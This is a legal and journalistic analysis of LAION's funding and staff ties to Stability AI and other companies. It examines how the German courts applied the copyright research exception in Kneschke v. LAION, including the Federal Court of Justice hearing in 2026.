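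This help was probably worth more to LAION than its cash value. Hochlehnert and colleagues note that video platforms can restrict large-scale downloads. To get 80 million videos, they used 2,000 virtual servers and a residential proxy network, which passes requests through home internet connections so that they look like ordinary viewers' traffic. They do not name the network, but Grass's business closely fits the description. Grass also has a commercial interest in video data: another company, Inference.net, trained a video-captioning model on footage from Grass's collection of over a billion videos. Grass gave LAION technical access, and its chief executive became a co-author. That is a closer tie, at least formally, than Mostaque's to LAION-5B, since the LAION-5B paper thanks him but does not list him as an author.

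### What the association's accounts could show

Acknowledgements name donors but almost never give amounts, so they cannot be used to calculate LAION's income. The association's annual accounts are the obvious source, but the board is required to give them only to members. Without the accounts, an outsider cannot tell whether Stability AI ever transferred money to LAION, how much of LAION's income it provided, or when it stopped. The company's absence from the 2026 paper suggests that its support had ended by then, but does not show when it ended or rule out help with other projects.

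Even complete accounts from LAION would omit much of the support for its work. Jülich's computing time goes to research projects at the centre, EU grants go to the universities and institutes that employ LAION's members, and a company can give a volunteer access to its cluster without involving the association. The sums in the association's accounts may well be as small as Schuhmann's remarks suggest, even though the work done in LAION's name uses millions of GPU hours on other organisations' computers.

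## Whether Stability AI controlled LAION or had privileged access

The LAION-5B paper of October 2022 lists two people, Richard Vencu and Katherine Crowson, under both LAION and Stability AI. Vencu is the more important link because he, unlike Crowson, is one of LAION's founders. Bloomberg reported that Mostaque hired two LAION researchers when he launched Stability AI, and these may be the same two people.

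Robert Kneschke, the photographer who sued LAION in Hamburg, told the Regional Court that one of LAION's co-founders worked for an AI company as "Head of Machine Learning Operations" and that another LAION member was a "Research Scientist" there. The published judgment blanks out the names of people and companies. But Kneschke also said that the company's founder had claimed in an interview to have financed the dataset, which fits Mostaque. Vencu is the only LAION founder whom the paper lists under Stability AI, so he was almost certainly the co-founder Kneschke meant. The research scientist may have been Crowson.

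It is less clear when they joined the company. LAION's team filtered the data between September 2021 and January 2022 and released it in March 2022. The paper shows that Vencu held both posts by October 2022, and Kneschke described the co-founder's job as current in a brief he filed after suing in 2023. If Vencu joined Stability AI after the release, he helped build the dataset as a volunteer and later went to work for the dataset's best-known user. If he joined earlier, the company was paying one of the dataset's builders, who could see the data before the public did. That would considerably strengthen the critics' case, though it would not prove that Stability AI gave LAION orders.

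There is no evidence that anyone from Stability AI sat on LAION's board. LAION told the court that neither the company nor any of its legal representatives was a member of the association. A company's legal representatives are the directors who can sign for it, so the statement covers Mostaque but not an ordinary employee such as Vencu. Kneschke alleged that the company had filled "relevant posts" at LAION with its own staff, but the only people he named were the co-founder and the research scientist, and he did not describe either as a board member. A board seat would have been his strongest evidence, and he could have looked it up in the register of associations, so there probably wasn't one.

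### What the research exception requires

Kneschke sells his pictures through stock agencies. In the second half of 2021, LAION downloaded a watermarked preview of one of his photographs from an agency's website to check whether the caption matched the image. He asked the court to forbid LAION from copying that photograph for AI training datasets. LAION agreed that it had made a copy but argued that the law allowed it to do so.

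German copyright law has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to extract information such as patterns and correlations. Section 44b lets anyone copy works for this purpose unless the rights holder has opted out in machine-readable form. The Regional Court leaned towards treating the agency's notice as a valid opt-out, but the Higher Regional Court held that it was not. Rights holders cannot opt out of section 60d, the research exception, but only research organisations can use it, so LAION's relationship with Stability AI became a legal question.

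An organisation can use Section 60d only if it is copying for scientific research. The Regional Court defined this as the methodical and systematic pursuit of new knowledge. It includes preparatory work, such as collecting data for later analysis, and the research does not have to succeed. Kneschke had asked what was scientific about a collection that LAION handed to other companies. The judges answered that publishing the dataset free of charge was enough, since this made it available to people who study neural networks. They did not have to decide whether LAION also did research by building its own models.

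The organisation must also be a university, a research institute or another institution that conducts research. It must pursue non-commercial purposes, reinvest all its profits in research, or work in the public interest under a state-recognised mandate. LAION relied on the non-commercial condition.

Even an organisation that passes these tests loses the exception if a private company it cooperates with has both decisive influence over it and preferential access to its research results. Either condition alone is not enough, so the exception would survive if a company controlled a research group but received the results at the same time as everyone else, or if it bought early access to the results of a group it did not control.

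Section 60d does not define decisive influence, but the recitals of the EU directive behind it, Directive 2019/790, refer to control that comes from "structural situations", such as being a shareholder or member. This explains why LAION stressed that the company was not a member. The recitals are also slightly stricter than the German text on access, because they exclude organisations where a company's control *could* result in preferential access, while Section 60d refers to a company that *has* such access.

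### The Regional Court's reasoning

The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed the suit on 27 September 2024. In deciding whether LAION's purpose was non-commercial, it held that only the specific research activity counts and that how an institution is organised and financed is irrelevant. It took this rule from a recital in an older EU copyright directive. Wolters Kluwer's *German Regional Court Landgericht of Hamburg paves the way* also reports that the character of the activity is "the sole determining factor". So even if Kneschke had proved that Stability AI paid for the entire dataset, that would not have made the work commercial.

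The judges might have ruled differently if LAION had built the dataset partly to develop a paid service of its own, but Kneschke had not alleged this and they saw no sign of it. They did not count commercial use by others against LAION, and they would not treat an AI company's business as LAION's own merely because some LAION members had paid jobs there.

The remaining issue was the exclusion for company influence. The judges held that its wording puts the burden of proof on the person who invokes it, so Kneschke had to prove both decisive influence and preferential access.

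Kneschke argued that Stability AI had direct influence over LAION because it had financed the dataset and placed its staff in the association. The judges found that this argument lacked substance and that the jobs of two association members did not establish a decisive influence on LAION's research. They added that Kneschke had not alleged that Stability AI received the dataset early. He had said only that it trained its service on the data, which anyone could do after the release.

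### The $5,000 chat

Kneschke had evidence about early access, but it seems to have concerned a company other than Stability AI. On 3 July 2024, eight days before the hearing, he submitted a chat from 28 September 2021. By his account, a LAION co-founder had urged the others to hurry with a dataset because someone, or that person's company, had given them $5,000. Kneschke said this person worked for a commercial AI provider. The co-founder allegedly added that LAION should hand over the data even if it could not yet make the dataset public.

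Because LAION did not dispute that the chat took place, it is the evidence in the case that is hardest to reconcile with LAION's claim that it releases everything to everyone at the same time. The judges described the data as an earlier, smaller dataset. LAION had already announced LAION-400M in August, so the chat may have been about an intermediate stage between LAION-400M and LAION-5B.

The judges left open whether the chat meant what Kneschke thought it meant and whether an offer of early access is enough under Section 60d. They noted that he had not claimed that LAION actually handed over the data. They did not need to settle either question because he had not shown that the company behind the $5,000 had a decisive influence on LAION. The staff ties he had described were with two other companies.

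Kneschke thus had some evidence of staff ties to one company and some evidence of early access for another, but the statute requires a single company to have both influence and access. Because the names are blanked out, it is impossible to say for certain who gave the $5,000. Hugging Face made a donation in 2021, which would fit the date, but the money could also have come from a sponsor that LAION never thanked in public. If the judges distinguished the companies correctly, the donor was not Stability AI.

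Still, the chat suggests that in 2021 at least one of LAION's founders thought it reasonable to offer a small donor the data before its public release. Stability AI gave help worth more than $5,000, which raises the question of whether LAION made it a similar offer. No such offer has come to light.

Stability AI provided hosting for LAION around the time of the dataset's release. If LAION stored the dataset there before publishing it, Stability AI may have been technically able to read it early. A lead of a few days or weeks would probably have made little difference, since Stable Diffusion came out months later.

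### The Higher Regional Court's reasoning

Kneschke appealed to the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht and lost again on 10 December 2025. The court's press release, *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), states that LAION could rely on the research exception because building the dataset was applied research, a methodical and verifiable step towards later knowledge. The judges held that the exception still applied even though companies could also use the dataset, because no private company had a decisive influence on LAION.

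Freshfields' *AI Training & Copyright Part 2* (2026), a law firm's analysis, is more cautious, reporting that the judges saw "no evidence" of decisive influence by any private company, or of preferential access to the dataset. The two versions can be reconciled. When the plaintiff bears the burden of proof, a civil court treats a fact he has failed to prove as absent, and a short press release can make this sound like a positive finding.

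The Higher Regional Court also held that the general exception in Section 44b covered the copying, which gave LAION a second ground for winning. The Regional Court had left this question open. Freshfields suspects that the judges added the second ground to make their ruling harder to overturn. It makes LAION's independence less important to the result, since Section 44b applies to companies and non-profits alike. On that reasoning, Stability AI could have downloaded the same photograph for the same check in Germany and won too. This somewhat weakens the "data laundering" argument, at least for the collection of data in 2021, because a company that can lawfully do its own copying has less need of a non-profit to do it.

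### How much the rulings prove

The rulings establish only that Kneschke did not prove a specific, demanding kind of control, and they leave open whether Stability AI had some lesser influence on LAION. A donor can affect a volunteer group's plans without a vote or a seat on the board. For example, if a company owns the processors a group needs for its next model, the group may choose projects the company likes. Neither ruling, as far as its reasoning is public, addresses whether dependence on donated computing can amount to decisive influence. The directive's examples of shareholders and members suggest that such dependence usually would not.

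The rulings are also limited by timing, because the suit was about a copy that LAION made in the second half of 2021, when Stability AI's role was still small or just beginning. The best evidence of closeness comes from 2022, when Vencu and Crowson had their double affiliations, LAION's members used the company's cluster, and Schuhmann discussed the launch of Stable Diffusion as a "cooperative" effort. Stability AI could have gained influence that year without affecting the legality of a download in 2021.

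The Regional Court also did not have to test LAION's account, parts of which are hard to believe. LAION admitted that Stability AI had provided computing resources in LAION's founding phase, but said that it had received no money from the company and that there had been no further cooperation. Yet LAION's acknowledgements credit Mostaque with financial support. LAION may have meant that no money reached its bank account, for instance because Mostaque paid cloud bills directly. The claim of "no further cooperation" is harder to explain, because LAION's members went on to use the company's cluster.

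If LAION used "founding phase" to mean the months around its founding meeting in July 2021, Stability AI's computing help came before or during the work on LAION-5B, and earlier than the hosting the company has admitted to in London. This would support the critics on timing. But LAION's lawyers may have used the phrase loosely to mean the first year or so.

LAION also told the court that another body had given it computing resources in the same period. The name is redacted in the judgment, but the German grammar fits the Jülich research centre. If LAION did have a public alternative from the start, Stability AI would have had less leverage over it.

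The outcome is still some evidence in LAION's favour. Kneschke had a strong reason to look for proof of control, and LAION's members had discussed much of their work on a chat server that anyone could join. He produced only two job titles, a boast by Stability AI's founder and a chat that apparently concerned another donor. If Stability AI had routinely told LAION what to collect, some trace of it would probably have appeared on the server.

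One can fairly object that the Regional Court's approach makes company funding almost impossible to challenge. The judges held that financing doesn't bear on whether the purpose was commercial, so it can matter only as evidence of decisive influence. The plaintiff must prove that influence, but the association and the company have the contracts, accounts and employment dates. German civil procedure offers a partial remedy, because a court can require the better-informed side to respond in detail once the plaintiff has given concrete indications. The Regional Court did not do this, presumably because it thought Kneschke's indications were too weak.

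The court's defenders can reply that lawmakers intended this, since the directive's recitals say that research organisations should keep the exception when they partner with private companies, as European universities routinely do. If a corporate grant made research commercial, many university laboratories would lose the exception. This is a good argument for ignoring the source of money in general. It is weaker in a case like LAION's, where a donor went on to build its main product on the results. But lawmakers chose to address that risk through the test of influence and access, which Kneschke did not meet.

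Legal commentators have paid more attention to other parts of the case than to company influence over LAION. *The case of LAION* (Pesch, 2025), a translation of the first ruling with a critical comment, concentrates on whether training AI models is data mining and on what makes an opt-out machine-readable. Its four headnotes include the court's view that a free dataset is non-commercial whatever companies do with it later, but none covers the exclusion for company influence. In the Netherlands, the headnote to *Kneschke/LAION* (2025), an annotated report of the same ruling, simply records that LAION qualified as a non-profit research institution. HLC's summary of the appeal ruling omits decisive influence. This focus is understandable, since the other questions affect every AI developer in Europe, while company influence matters only for research bodies with close company ties.

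### The case at the Federal Court of Justice

The Higher Regional Court allowed a further appeal, and Preiss (2025) reported in *Laion AI image scraping row escalates as photographer appeals* that December that Kneschke had filed one. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, heard the case on 3 September 2026. According to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute, *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that LAION's download was a copy in the legal sense, so the remaining question was whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that comparing one picture with one caption is not data mining, because data mining means evaluating large amounts of data. LAION's lawyer called the comparison a textbook example of data mining.

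The court did not rule that day. Koch said it would have to refer any open questions about the EU directive to the European Court of Justice in Luxembourg. A week later, Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) described the German judges as "poised" to do so and listed research exemptions among the issues. The case was still undecided in early December. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), an item on a news digest site, gives 17 December as the date of the decision, which may be a referral instead of a final judgment.

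Stability AI's influence is unlikely to be central to that decision. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) gives the Federal Court's announcement of the hearing in English. The announcement summarises the appeal ruling without mentioning decisive influence, and its extract from Section 60d omits the exclusion. The Federal Court also reviews points of law and relies on the lower courts' findings of fact, so evidence such as the date of Vencu's employment contract could normally be introduced only if the judges sent the case back to Hamburg.
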